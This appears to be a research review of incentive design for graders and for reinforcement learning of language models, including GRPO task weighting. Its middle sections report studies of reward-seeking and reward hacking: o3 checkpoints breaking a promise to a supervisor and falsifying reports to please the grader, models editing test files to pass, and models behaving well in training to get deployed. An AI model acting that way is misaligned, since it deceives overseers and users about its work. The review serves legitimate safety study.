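A threshold can be higher than one. With a threshold of η, a student who gives k right answers and no wrong ones scores 1 if k is at least η. Otherwise the score is 1/2^(η − k), the chance of guessing the missing answers correctly. Any wrong answer still gives 0.

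The best threshold depends on how reliably work produces answers, as the table shows for ten equally hard questions. "All ten" is the gain from working on every question instead of none, and "tenth" is the gain from working on the last question after deciding to work on the other nine.

| Rule | All ten, p = 0.1 | Tenth, p = 0.1 | All ten, p = 0.9 | Tenth, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
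| Threshold of 1 | 0.33 | 0.019 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| Threshold of 5 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Threshold of 10 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

When work rarely succeeds, a threshold of one is best and a threshold of ten gives almost no incentive. A student who gets three out of ten answers right raises their score from 0.001 to 0.008. Under the average, the same three answers would add 0.15. A high threshold can therefore discourage the students who find the work hardest.

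When work nearly always succeeds, a threshold of five gives a student a very large gain for working on some questions, but the student can reach it without working on the tenth. Only the threshold of ten gives a strong reason to work on every question, much like MacDonald and Marx's pay for joint success.

The threshold of ten also makes effort all-or-nothing. Each extra question is worth more than the one before, so the student chooses between working on all ten and working on none. At p = 0.9, the student works on all ten if each takes less than about 0.06 in effort, and on none if each takes more. Under the average, the limit is 0.045. The student will therefore work on questions that take somewhat more effort under the threshold than under the average, but a small rise in the effort required can make the student drop all ten.

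### What averaging does better

An average uses every answer, so it measures the student more consistently and in more detail. In the ten-question example with p = 0.1, the scores of students who read the homework have a standard deviation of about 0.05 under the average and 0.24 when each student picks the question. Letting students pick also hides differences between them. A student who learns 30% of the answers and one who learns 60% have expected averages of 0.65 and 0.80, but if they pick the question, their expected scores are 0.99 and almost exactly 1. Grading errors also matter more when students pick. If the grader marks one right answer wrong, the average falls by 0.1, but a student who picked that question loses the whole point.

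In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) suggest a mixture of the two. Their system uses a language model to turn a reviewer's written homework review, and the instructor's, into lists of points on which each agrees, disagrees or offers no opinion. It can then group the points into topics, score the reviewer's most informative point within each topic, and average across topics. If the ten questions above formed two topics of five, the gain from reading would be 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.17, both between the values for the two simpler rules.

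Grouping doesn't stop reviewers from concentrating on easy points. A reviewer can comment on the length of a submission without following the proof. Wu and Hartline therefore also try a version that counts only the two topics with the most points. They reason that those topics usually take more work to assess.

Several versions of the rules were tested on student reviews from three university classes. Scores computed from the text of the reviews matched the students' overall grades better than the instructor's own review scores did. But the students had already written the reviews, so the test can't show whether any of the rules would have made them work harder.

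### Tasks that look harder

So far, the teacher has known the right answers. When nobody knows them, one option is peer prediction, which scores each person's report against other people's reports. But everyone can agree without working, for instance by always reporting "good".

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use reports on several tasks to prevent this. A grader's score on an item is 1 for agreeing with another grader or 0 for disagreeing, minus the probability that the two would agree if each reported "good" at random, as often as they did on other items.

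Suppose 80% of items are good and graders who work are right 90% of the time. Two such graders agree on 82% of items. Each reports "good" 74% of the time, so they would agree 61.5% of the time if they reported at random at that rate. The average reward is the difference, about 0.205. A grader who always reports "good" agrees with a working grader 74% of the time, but chance agreement is also 74%, so the average reward is 0.

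Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works and reports honestly, each grader does best to do the same. This requires that no grader can identify a task on which the others are likely to be less accurate than usual, because a grader could earn more by skipping the work on such a task. They also prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays graders more, under the stronger condition that graders can't tell tasks apart before working on them.

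These conditions can easily fail when graders can tell which items are hard. If even hard-working graders are right only 60% of the time on hard items, the reward for a batch of them is about 0.013 per item, a sixteenth of the reward in the example above. A grader who works only for a reward of at least 0.05 per item would work on the easy batch and guess on the hard one. The rule suits tasks that look alike, such as anonymous answers to the same homework problem, better than a mixture in which the hard items stand out.

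One remedy is to give larger rewards for hard tasks. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider people who check AI-suggested labels. If the AI is almost always right, checking rarely changes the result, so paying for correct labels gives people little reason to check. In a simple version of the model, a checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them e²/2 and gives them a probability e of correcting an AI error. Getting an effort of 0.5 requires a payment of 50 per correct label if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

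Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The principal shows a wrong suggestion on a random fraction ρ of items and pays a bonus b if the person corrects it. A risk-neutral person then chooses an effort of ρ × b, however accurate the AI is. Planting errors in 5% of items with a bonus of 10 gives an effort of 0.5 and an expected bonus payment of 0.25 per item. This works only if people can't recognise the planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, because these look like any other suggestion.

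They also suggest larger bonuses for harder items, using the AI's confidence to estimate difficulty. Because effort depends on ρ × b, planting errors more often among hard items would have the same effect, but their scheme uses one rate for all items.

However, in the best plan that Yin and colleagues work out for one simple case with a fixed rate of planted errors, the bonus is the same for every item. The principal instead asks a person to check more often on items where the AI's predictions tend to be further off. That case assumes that every item is equally hard for a person to check, so "hard" there means hard for the AI. If some items were twice as hard for people to check, an equal bonus would get half as much effort on them, and the principal would have to double the bonus to make up the difference.

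## Do results about paid workers apply to trained models?

The workers and students in these theories want a reward, prefer to avoid effort, and know the rules before they start. A language model in training isn't paid, and it need not want reward or even have a concept of it. Results about workers carry over only if something in training has the same effect as pay and something else has the same effect as reluctance to make an effort.

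### Reward selects behaviour

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against assuming that a trained model takes on reward as its goal. If a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, training strengthens the parts of its program that recognise trash and move the robot towards it, but the robot may never come to value reward itself.

Training can also change how much effort a model puts into a task. Suppose a model checks its code in one rollout out of ten, and the code it checks passes the tests more often. The rollouts with checking tend to get positive advantages, so each update makes checking a little more likely. Eventually the model checks most of its code, much as a worker would if each passing test earned a bonus.

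*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that very different motivations can produce the same high-scoring behaviour. One model might pursue reward itself. Another might have a long-term goal and behave well in training so that developers deploy it. A third might have a collection of habits, each suited to one kind of task. Training doesn't select between these motivations if they earn the same reward, but the models may act differently once nobody is grading them. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that this account leaves out how a model's reflection might change its motivations.

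For predictions about training itself, a model's motivation often doesn't matter. If training finds the behaviour with the highest average reward, the model will divide limited effort as a reward-maximising worker would. But training may not find that behaviour, because it can only reinforce what turns up in rollouts, whereas a worker can respond to a bonus that nobody has ever earned. Suppose a model earns reward only for succeeding at two things together, and does so once in 1,000 attempts. About 98% of groups of 16 rollouts will then contain no success, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without some kinds of cheating that would have raised their reward, because those kinds never came up.

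### What makes effort costly

A computer doesn't get tired, but training and deployment both have limits that can force a model to trade one use of effort against another. The most obvious is the cap that developers put on the length of a rollout, which means that tokens used to explain an answer can't be used to check it. But each prompt has its own token allowance, so this limit forces trade-offs within an answer, not between tasks. Long reasoning about a mathematics problem doesn't reduce the tokens available for a coding problem, whereas a teacher must divide one working day among all subjects.

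A penalty on length can still lead to neglect of a whole task. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent who chooses how many tokens to buy for a piece of work. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k is how fast it gets there. If a training reward is accuracy minus a penalty c for each token, the same mathematics gives the best length:

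x = (1/k) ln(Mk/c)

With M = 0.8, k = 0.001 and c = 0.0002, the best length is about 1,390 tokens, which gives an accuracy of 0.6. On a harder task with M = 0.2, the best length is zero, because the penalty for the first token is as large as the accuracy it adds. Raising the harder task's mixture weight doesn't change the best length, since the weight multiplies the penalty as well as the accuracy.

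Sreenivas and Larson also allow for a "burn-in", a number of tokens that a reasoning model must generate before its accuracy rises above zero. In the first example, reasoning is worth the penalty only if the burn-in is shorter than about 1,600 tokens. A worker could calculate this in advance, but a model whose rollouts all stop before the burn-in ends gets no correct answers to learn from.

Companies also pay for the computing their models use. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, propose treating an AI agent as if it maximised payment minus the cost of its work, though they acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. They cite Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed a drop in its performance on complex engineering work to two changes: the model now decided how long to think, and the default effort level was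 medium. The company chose to economise in this case, so the example is weak evidence that models themselves weigh payment against cost.

Tasks compete for training time and the model's capacity, but training doesn't compare complete plans for dividing effort among them, as a worker might. Each update follows the direction in which the average reward currently rises fastest, so training can favor a task that improves immediately over one whose gains would be worthwhile but take longer.

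### A model of ungraded work

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems. They divide the quality of an answer into N dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. The agent splits a fixed budget of effort among them, with diminishing returns on each. The grader covers only the first K dimensions.

Each quality has a true value wᵢ to the developer, and each graded quality has a reward weight rᵢ. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising total quality under these effective weights:

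- graded quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- ungraded quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the grader determines the agent's behaviour. The rest depends on whatever the agent has absorbed of the developer's real aims. At λ = 0 the agent does exactly what the developer wants, and at λ = 1 it ignores everything the grader doesn't cover.

Wang and Huang prove that ungraded qualities get less effort than they should whenever λ is above 0 and every quality gets some effort. The weights on ungraded qualities have shrunk the most relative to their true values, and the agent divides its effort so that a little more would add the same weighted amount whichever quality received it. If one ungraded quality got at least its ideal effort, every other ungraded quality would therefore have to get at least its ideal effort too, and every graded quality would have to get more than its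 ideal. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

For example, suppose three qualities are equally valuable (wᵢ = 1), and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The grader covers two of them, each with a reward weight of 0.9. The ideal plan divides effort equally among the three qualities.

| λ | Effort on each graded quality | Effort on the ungraded quality | Total value lost |
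|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 14% |

The loss is small at first because the graded qualities gain some of what the ungraded one loses. It would matter more if the answer were useless without the ungraded quality.

### Correcting the distortion index

To predict which qualities get too much effort and which too little, Wang and Huang define a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the true value:

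Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a graded quality, and Dᵢ = 1 − λ for an ungraded one

Their Corollary 1 is wrong. It states that a graded quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. In the example with λ = 0.5, both graded qualities have an index of 0.95, so the corollary predicts too little effort on them, but each gets 0.44, more than the ideal of 0.33.

The index should be compared with an average of all the indices rather than a fixed number, because multiplying every effective weight by ten would multiply every index by ten but leave the division of effort unchanged. With square-root returns, this average is the square root of the average squared index, counting each quality in proportion to its ideal effort. In the example the average is 0.83, so an index of 0.95 correctly predicts too much effort.

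The opposite error is also possible. If the two reward weights were 1.2 and 3, the first quality would have an index of 1.1 but get only 0.22 of the effort, because the second would take most of it. Wang and Huang also rank qualities by their index to predict which get the most effort, but this works only if all are equally valuable. For example, an ungraded quality worth 3 would have an index of 0.5, yet it would get about 2.5 times as much effort as a graded quality worth 1 with a reward weight of 0.9.

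The corrected index is still useful because, whenever the indices differ, the model puts too much effort into the quality with the highest index and too little into the one with the lowest. Wang and Huang's examples include sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. If human raters reward pleasant answers more than developers would like and accurate answers less, the index for user satisfaction will be higher than the index for accuracy. Wang and Huang report no experiments, so how well the index predicts real training is untested.

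Wang and Huang also argue that neglect gets worse as agents gain tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools could bring 55 qualities to check, one for each tool and one for each pair, and twenty tools could bring 210. They say one overall score could not cover them all because a single number carries too little information. But in their own model, a single score that adds up every quality at its true value gives exactly the ideal plan. Similarly, a single test of whether a whole job succeeded may depend on dozens of steps. An agent's incentive to maintain a quality depends on whether neglecting it lowers the score, not on how many separate scores there are.

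For the same reason, the model predicts no neglect among tasks that are all graded and weighted at their true value. If effort is then split unevenly, like the worker's 90/10, the developer wants it split that way.

### When work on one thing improves another

The most doubtful assumption for a neural network is that effort on one quality doesn't affect the others. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that in economics, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula allows for both. If practising basic skills made thinking skills easier to teach, so that C₁₂ in the teacher example were −0.5, the best rate for test results would rise from 1 to 1.5.

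Wang and Huang accept that careful reasoning might improve several qualities at once, but they say this only weakens the neglect unless the link between the qualities is perfect. A small change to the example shows otherwise. It keeps λ at 0.5 and assumes that each unit of effort on a graded quality also does some fraction of a unit's work for the ungraded one.

Without any spillover, the ungraded quality ends up 40% below its level in the ideal plan. With a spillover of 20%, it ends up 16% below. In this example, the shortfall disappears once the spillover exceeds about 27%. The ideal plan then puts all the effort into the two graded qualities, because that is also the best way to improve the third, and the agent does the same.

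Training a model on one task can improve or harm its performance on others, because every task changes the same parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reflect without any reward for reflection, whereas NVIDIA's training on a single environment harmed results elsewhere. If training on a graded quality damages an ungraded one, the neglect of the ungraded quality will be worse than Wang and Huang's model predicts. The theory gives no way to predict whether one task will help or harm another, so the effect has to be measured for each pair.

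### Do models act on what they think the grader wants?

Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. This would detect a model that works harder when there are signs it will be graded, but not one that skips ungraded work out of habit, because that model would skip the work with or without evaluation.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the first kind of behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader change what it does. Their shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simple example. When a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones,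 the model answered 4.

Describing a grader in the prompt is an unreliable test, because models often recognise it as one. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

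grader gap = (how often the first copy uses a style, when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often the second copy uses it, when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. The documents contrast what the grader wants with what users want because, if they mentioned only the grader, a model might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users wanted it too.

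The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that involved no safety training. They tested three choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

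In one later test with more at stake, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
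|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

The method also identified models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. For one choice of style, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The method was less accurate for a model that the researchers had trained to please users. That model still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

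The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The study also didn't measure effort, since one coding style takes about as much work as another and breaking a promise isn't the same as cutting corners. But the study does show that beliefs about the grader can strongly affect a model's behaviour, and that this effect can grow during reinforcement learning. Such a model could respond to a scoring rule more like a worker, by anticipating what will earn reward.

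### Responses to stated incentives

In two other experiments, researchers described incentives to models that had already been trained. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gave a model 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. With a neutral prompt, the model completed 54. When the prompt said that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, it used about 7% more tokens and completed 52, a difference from 54 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

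This is weak evidence that such talk has no effect, because nearly all the failures were among 15 scheduling tasks, leaving little room for improvement on the rest. Su also reports that success rose to 100% under an "allocation" policy, which sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger token budget and gave every failed task a second try. That gain therefore comes from more resources, not from a response to incentives.

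In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave models exact payoffs and found much clearer responses. In one version of the experiment, a model could either answer its own question for 0.35 points or give up k points to discover a hidden danger in another agent's task. Discovering the danger always led to the team's success, which was worth 1 point in total, and the model received a share α of that point. Helping therefore earned the model more only if α was above 0.35 + k.

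Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each model at nine costs. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to helping at the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013. Sol never helped when helping earned 0.05 points less than the alternative, and always helped when it earned 0.05 points more. The average errors for Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 were 0.024 and 0.030.

Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own score. It had correctly identified which choice would earn more points, and in some of its explanations it put the other agent's safety first. But its behaviour depended heavily on the setting. In a fuller version of the game, where the model had to pass on its warning and the other agent had to use it, Fable 5 looked for the danger in 55.6% of cases when it lost no points by doing so, and in only 5.6% when it lost 0.15 points.

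The costs in these games were numbers in a prompt and did not require the model to use more tokens or time. The results therefore show how closely models follow a stated objective. But training on an average reward can change how much effort a model makes even if the model is never told the average.

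## How does a task's difficulty change its share of training?

GRPO's training signal comes only from differences in reward between rollouts on the same prompt. If a model nearly always fails or nearly always passes a task, few groups of rollouts contain both right and wrong answers, so the task has little effect on the model even if it has the same mixture weight as the other tasks. When rewards are either right or wrong, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

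### The size of one update

In the earlier example, where two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In the average over the group, the two right answers have a combined weight of 2 × 1.73 / 8, or 0.433, and the six wrong ones −0.433.

The standard deviation of the eight rewards is also 0.433. Bay and Yearick prove that these numbers always match. If k of G answers are right, and k is neither 0 nor G, then:

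update = σ × contrast, where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The contrast is the average direction of change for the right answers minus the average direction for the wrong ones. The factor σ comes from the advantages. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, so the k right answers have a combined weight of k(G − k)/(G²σ) in the average. Since k(G − k)/G² equals σ², this weight is σ. The same steps give −σ for the wrong answers.

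Without division by σ, the update would be σ² times the contrast. Dividing by σ cancels one of the two factors, so the update remains proportional to σ.

In a group of eight answers, σ is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.331 when one or seven are correct, and 0 when all or none are correct. The formula doesn't account for partial credit, the cap on each update, or any penalty for drifting from a reference model.

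### Silent groups

A silent group is one whose rewards are all the same. If p is the pass rate, the probability that a rollout on the prompt is correct, then the chance of a silent group is:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group is silent, because all its attempts succeed or all fail, is under 1% at p = 0.5, 66% at p = 0.05 and 85% at p = 0.98. The model may still have more to learn from a task when a group is silent. At p = 0.98 it fails one attempt in 50, but most groups of eight contain no failure. With 64 rollouts per prompt, the chance of silence falls to 4% at p = 0.05 and 27% at p = 0.98, but each prompt needs eight times as many rollouts.

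Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups would be on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. For each problem, the collection records how many of 64 attempts the model Llama-3.1-8B got right. At those pass rates, 44% of groups of eight and 32% of groups of 16 would be silent. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and got all 64 right on 7.2%.

Counts from real training runs are similar. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports on the first 200 steps of GRPO training for three sizes of the Qwen3 base model, with eight rollouts per prompt. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, only about 34% of groups had mixed results, while 61% were all wrong and 5% all correct. The larger models had mixed results in 44% to 49% of groups, and more of their groups that gave no training signal were all correct. As models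 improve, prompts they have already mastered therefore account for more of the groups that give no signal.

### Three tasks with equal weights

Suppose a developer trains a model equally often on coding, olympiad mathematics and instruction following, with eight rollouts per prompt. The model passes 50% of its rollouts in coding, 5% in olympiad mathematics and 98% in instruction following. A task's average update is the average of σ over every possible number of passing rollouts, weighted by the probability of each number. If the contrast has the same size in every task, each task's share of training is proportional to its average update.

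| Task | Pass rate | Silent groups | Average σ | Training share | Share without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.464 | 73% | 79% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 0.05 | 66% | 0.117 | 19% | 15% |
| Instruction following | 0.98 | 85% | 0.050 | 8% | 6% |

Each task supplies a third of the prompts, but coding supplies nearly three-quarters of the update. Raising a task's mixture weight only partly corrects this imbalance. If the developer drew half of all prompts from olympiad mathematics and a quarter from each of the other two tasks, olympiad mathematics would supply only 31% of the update.

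Larger groups make the shares more even. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the shares are 68%, 22% and 10%, and with very large groups they approach 58%, 25% and 16%. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of 11 gives 95% of the large-group update at p = 0.5, but that a prompt with p = 0.05 needs a group of 69 to reach the same percentage. Without the division by σ, the average update is p(1 − p) times (G − 1)/G. Because (G − 1)/G is the same for every task, larger groups don't change the shares in the last column.

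The shares also change as the model learns. Once coding reaches a pass rate of 0.98, olympiad mathematics supplies 54% of the update if its own pass rate is still 0.05. The model can therefore learn a hard task later, after it has learned easier ones. By then, however, the three average updates add up to only about a third of their initial total, and the developer may already have stopped training.

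In the example, every prompt in a task has the same pass rate, but in real tasks pass rates vary between prompts. If a model always solved half of a task's prompts and never solved the other half, the task's average pass rate would be 0.5, but no group would contain both passes and failures, so none would provide a learning signal. A task's share of training therefore depends on the spread of its pass rates as well as their average. The size of the reward differences within groups can also vary between tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

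### Too much weight or too little?

Researchers disagree about whether GRPO favours very easy and very hard questions or neglects them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives higher weights to questions that are too easy or too hard, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO gives these questions disproportionately small weights, and *MCPO* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *Harder Is Better* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) agree.

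Both sides have the mathematics right, but they compare different things:

| Right answers out of 8 | Weight without dividing (σ²) | Weight under GRPO (σ) | Effect of dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 | × 3.0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 | × 2.3 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.484 | × 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | × 2.0 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares GRPO with the plain gradient of the pass rate. Dividing by σ triples the weight of a group with one right answer but only doubles the weight of an evenly split group, so GRPO favours the extremes relative to the plain gradient. *DisCO* considers the weight after the division, when a group with one right answer still has only two-thirds of the weight of an evenly split one. Removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, lowers that to 44%.

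A lopsided group of answers can contain a larger single advantage than an evenly split group, yet have a smaller total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, confuses the two when it states that GRPO "shouts loudest about the prompts that are almost decided". In a group with seven right answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each right answer has an advantage of 0.38, so the absolute values add up to 5.3. In an evenly split group of eight, every advantage is +1 or −1, and the total is 8.

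The best weights depend on what the developer wants to maximise. The plain gradient maximises the average of the pass rate p, so a given gain counts the same on every task. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that GRPO, apart from its cap on updates, in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p), which is steepest near 0 and 1. If every mixed group had the same weight, as *DisCO* recommends, training would in effect maximise the average log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are even steeper at those extremes.

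| Weight of a mixed group | What training maximises, with large groups | Value of 0.05 → 0.10 relative to 0.50 → 0.55 | Coding / olympiad / instruction shares, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² (Dr. GRPO) | p | 1.0 | 79% / 15% / 6% |
| σ (GRPO) | 2 arcsin(√p) | 1.9 | 73% / 19% / 8% |
| The same for all | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 3.7 | 67% / 23% / 10% |

The last column shows that the choice of weights matters less here than how many groups contribute nothing to the update. Even if every mixed group counts equally, coding supplies two-thirds of the update, because nearly all of its groups are mixed and most of the other tasks' groups are not.

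Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, Big-Math problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would contribute 13.9% of the gradient without the division by σ and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups on those problems had identical rewards for every answer and so contributed nothing to the gradient.

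A modest difference in shares can add up over a run. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO after 150 steps. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so, unlike in a language model, learning one prompt could not help or harm performance on another.

### Tests of different weights

Li and colleagues tested *DisCO*'s claim by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model once with ordinary GRPO and once with the same weight for every question. With equal weights, the proportion of questions the model always got right rose faster, and the proportion it always got wrong was lower.

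The full DisCO method averaged 53.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Most of that gap may have other causes, since the method also removes GRPO's cap on updates, limits drift differently and concentrates on the wrong answers the model is most likely to give.

Dai and colleagues separated the effects more carefully. They replaced the standard deviation in GRPO's formula with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean. For right-or-wrong rewards, this gives every mixed group the same weight. They then gave harder questions extra weight, up to about 1.65 times that of the easiest. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged:

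- 37.6% with GRPO
- 37.7% when the loss was averaged only over mixed groups
- 38.7% when mixed groups also had equal weights
- 39.8% when harder questions also had extra weight

The full method also beat GRPO on three other models, by 1.3 to 1.7 points. In the three-task example, the method would raise olympiad mathematics' share of the update from 19% to 26% and leave instruction following at 8%. Extra weight for hard questions therefore does little for a task the model has nearly mastered.

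Liao and colleagues gave more weight to prompts that the model gets right more than half the time, which would raise instruction following's share of training in the example from 8% to 11%. This change alone made little difference to accuracy. With eight attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 40.4%, or one more right answer out of 240. The chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose slightly more, from 64.8% to 65.6%.

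Evidence on removing the division is mixed. Dr. GRPO scored 0.2 points below GRPO in Dai and colleagues' main comparison and 1.4 points below it in *DisCO*'s tests of the smaller model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports the opposite for a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, where two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy and a standard run reached 52.6%. The gap between the two methods is about as large as the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss depends on answer length, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the division.

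*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of the division. Removing it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by an average of 0.06. The best choice may therefore depend on the task and the model.

A larger training share also doesn't guarantee progress on a hard task. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by difficulty and trained separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on each set. Only the copies trained on easier sets improved much on their own training problems. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning making small adjustments to what a model learned in pre-training, which isn't enough for problems that require something new. Silent groups would also slow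 progress on the hard sets, so the result doesn't show which cause matters more.

Even so, training on hard problems had some benefit. On a set of olympiad problems, the original model solved 68.8% at least once in 128 attempts. Training on the hard problems raised this to 69.9%, while training on the easy ones lowered it to 66.4% and training on the whole set to 67.9%. With four times as many steps on the hard problems, the model began to lose its ability to solve easier ones.

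All but one of the experiments in *DisCO*, *MCPO* and *Harder Is Better* used mathematics problems for training, and the exception used geometry questions with images. They show that the weighting of easy and hard problems of one kind can matter, but they don't test whether the same changes in weighting would help a neglected task in a mixture of tasks.

### Discarding silent groups

Many developers drop groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, rather than changing the weights. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a version called dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing new prompts to replace the dropped groups until the batch is full. *DAPO* reports that the proportion of prompts with only right answers kept rising during training, so without replacements each batch would contain progressively fewer useful groups.

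Adding dynamic sampling to the system's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. All the training problems were mathematics, so this result can't show whether dynamic sampling changes the balance between tasks.

In a mixture of tasks, discarding silent groups changes each task's share of the batch. Suppose the program in the three-task example draws 100 prompts from each task. About 99 coding groups will be mixed, but only 34 olympiad groups and 15 instruction-following groups. If the program fills the remaining places by drawing from the same equal mixture, the batch of 300 will contain about 201 coding groups, 68 olympiad groups and 30 instruction-following groups. The program can use almost every coding prompt, because those are of middling difficulty, but it must draw about seven instruction-following prompts to find one it can use.

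Ramesh and colleagues observed this mismatch in real training. Their mixture included logic puzzles and tasks that required inferring a rule from examples. The rule-inference tasks produced groups with no training signal much more often, and their share of the training batches fell well below their mixture weight.

However, discarding silent groups doesn't by itself change the training shares. Those groups contributed nothing to the update, and their replacements come from the same mixture, so coding still supplies 73% of the expected update. The average update roughly doubles in size because useful groups now fill the whole batch. Filtering therefore speeds up learning and makes the existing imbalance visible in the batch, but to correct the imbalance, a program would have to refill each task's places separately, as Ramesh and colleagues' sampler does.

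Filtering also needs many more rollouts. Bay and Yearick's simulation needed 3.5 times as many, mostly for the easiest and hardest prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises *DAPO* for concentrating training on a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems. It proposes generating more rollouts for hard prompts instead, so that a group is more likely to contain at least one success.

The groups that survive the filter also misrepresent how difficult a prompt is. A mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so a prompt with a true pass rate of 5% appears to have a pass rate of at least 12.5%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this selection biases the advantages and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For example, a right answer to that prompt would have an advantage of 4.36 if GRPO used the true pass rate, but its advantage in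 a group of eight can't exceed 2.65.

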